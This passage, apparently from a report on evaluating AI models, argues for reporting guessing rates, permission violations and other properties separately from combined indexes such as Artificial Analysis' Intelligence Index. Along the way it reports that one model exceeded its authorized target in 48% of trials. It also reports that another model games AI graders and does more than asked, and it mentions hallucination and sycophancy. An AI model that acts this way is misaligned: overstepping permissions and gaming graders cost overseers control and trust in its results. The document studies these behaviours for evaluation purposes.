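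*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, calls it the company's "most aligned model", a phrase that merges many properties. It also reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A company deciding whether to let an agent work on its own servers can use these results directly, unlike the general claim about alignment.

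Good results on one behavior don't carry over to the rest. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also reports that it is good at producing what an AI grader will reward and often does more than the user asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company has "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with. The commentary is one person's summary of mostly negative feedback and, like the expert testers' remarks about GPT-4o, is hard to turn into a score.

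### Guessing rates behind similar index scores

Among current models, too, a large difference in one property can leave a combined score almost unchanged. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The index is only a parallel case because it measures capability rather than helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but one of its components rewards models for not making up facts.

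That component comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version because tests that reward right answers, and don't penalize wrong ones, encourage developers to train models that attempt every question. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the "hallucination rate" is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

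This is a share of only the questions the model did not get right. It reflects honesty better than accuracy does, because a model can do well by admitting that it doesn't know the answer. It still doesn't measure lying, since a wrong answer can be sincere.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The index scores are from November 17, except Gemini 4 Argon's, which is from October 27.

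| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Date of guessing rate | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 17 | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 28 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 28 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% | October 28 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 28 | 50 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by two points on the index, but their guessing rates differ by 48 points. The guessing rate has a weight of only 5% in the current version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so this difference moves the index by 2.4 points. If the weight were about 9%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, the two models would tie. If it were higher, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead.

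The top model on the index, Claude Fable 5.2, also guesses often. Artificial Analysis reports that at maximum effort it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Its guessing rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right, or roughly 57%. A deployer that ranks models by the index but rules out any with a guessing rate above 20% would pass over the top two and choose Gemini 4 Carbon, if it can get access. In late October, Google was offering the model only to selected users.

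That choice is not right for everyone. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, so it knows considerably less than Fable 5.2. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to a deployer, a wrong one costs *k* points and any other response counts for nothing. The two models are then equally good when

79 − 12k = 58 − 4.6k

or when *k* is about 2.8. A researcher who checks every answer anyway should prefer Fable 5.2. A pharmacy that would pass wrong answers on to patients should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, or no model at all. The deployer needs both accuracy and the guessing rate to make this calculation, and the index gives neither.

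A few weeks earlier, on September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model had tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the version of the index then in use. In the October tests, Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate was 4% and GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests and weights on October 27, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and Gemini 4 Argon fell to 50. Since the models kept the same names and effort settings, the new index probably explains most of that change. Raschka, a machine learning researcher who uses the index as a broad check on new models, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as the models.

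Models can guess less often without becoming less accurate. The guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. At a weight of 5%, this 41-point improvement adds only about two points to the index, so the index can hide improvements as well as declines.

### Noise and false alarms

Separate scores rest on fewer questions than a combined score, and an evaluator can use Haberman's test to check whether one is too noisy to report. For a deployment decision, the size of the difference between models matters more. The 48-point gap between the guessing rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to be noise. Astra's accuracy is below Fable 5.2's 79%, so it must have missed at least 630 of the 3,000 questions, and its guessing rate has a sampling error of at most two points. The sampling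 error for Carbon is about one point.

Floors are more sensitive to noise, especially for rare behavior. If a model never does something forbidden in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 50 clean trials, the true rate could still be 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean trials. For a more common fault, the deployer can require a measured rate somewhat below the limit. With 1,000 dangerous questions and a limit of 10%, a model would pass with the same confidence only if about 8.4% or fewer of its answers were flagged.

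More figures also mean more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator checks ten separate scores, and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing has changed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A team that saw such alarms in four launches out of ten would soon stop taking them seriously. Repeating any failed test on fresh questions, and blocking the release only if it fails again, cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2.5%. But it also makes the team less likely to catch a real fault. A test that detects a fault nine times out of ten would detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

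Evaluators can reduce the problem further by deciding beforehand which few scores can stop a release. Developers can still use the others to decide what to work on. In 2025, OpenAI reasonably distinguished tests that block a release from tests that track progress, but it put the tests closest to honesty in the wrong group.

### Selective quotation and cost

A developer that publishes ten figures can advertise the best one. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at high effort and 4% at medium effort. A seller could quote the 4% next to the index score of 60, even though the 60 comes from the highest effort setting. A low rate can also look more impressive than it is. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest guessing rate on AA-Omniscience, 8%, and its name suggests that it is tiny by current standards. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

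Combined scores do not stop sellers from choosing the most favorable figure, because sellers can choose among combined scores too. OpenAI could point to Epoch's overall index for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic could point to the software index for Fable 5.1. A better protection is a fixed table that shows the same figures for every model at the same effort setting, preferably from an outside tester. It should pair scores where improving one can worsen the other, such as accuracy with the guessing rate, and the attack success rate with over-refusal.

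LLM judges are cheap, so cost is a weaker objection than it was when people did most of the grading. Building a good test costs far more than the grading, and developers have to rerun it for each update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Delays can cost more than the tests. A test that can block a release is worth running if

p × L > T + q × D

where *p* is the chance that it stops a release that would have gone wrong, *L* is the loss this avoids, *T* is the cost of the test, *q* is the chance of a false alarm and *D* is the cost of the delay that follows. In an invented example, a test costs $5,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing a failure that would cost $2 million, so the expected saving is $20,000. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a delay that costs $100,000, the expected cost is $10,000, and the test is worthwhile. If the delay costs $400,000, the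 expected cost is $25,000, and it isn't. A developer in that position would do better to make the test more accurate than to drop it, since halving the false alarms would bring the cost down to $15,000.

This calculation depends on who bears the loss. If a sycophantic assistant encourages someone to stop taking their medicine, the user suffers most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will run too few tests.

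### Ranking with floors and published weights

People who choose between models need a ranking in the end. Artificial Analysis defends its index on these grounds, as a helpful synthesis that may not suit every use. Separate reporting is compatible with this if the deployer applies floors first and weights second:

choose the model with the highest S among those with x_j ≥ f_j for every property j that has a floor

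Here S is the weighted sum, x_j is the score for property *j* and f_j is its floor. For this to work, the evaluator must publish the weights and the separate scores. Anyone can then keep the weights and add a floor, as in the example with guessing rates, or change the weights and rank the models again. A deployer with no special requirements can use the published ranking.

Some tests that Artificial Analysis runs already include floors. In its version of AutomationBench, where a model carries out office tasks in simulated business software, a model that breaks any of a task's rules scores zero on that task, however much of the work it completed. The coding test FrontierCode 2.0 has similar blocking checks. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document with even one material hallucination gets no credit.

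These floors apply to single tasks, so they don't guarantee anything about the model as a whole. A model that breaks a rule in a tenth of the AutomationBench tasks loses its credit for those tasks but can make up for it in the others. The test counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index, so even a model that broke a rule in every task would lose at most five points. A company that can't tolerate an assistant emailing the wrong client, for example, needs to see the share of tasks with violations separately and apply its own limit before it looks at the index.
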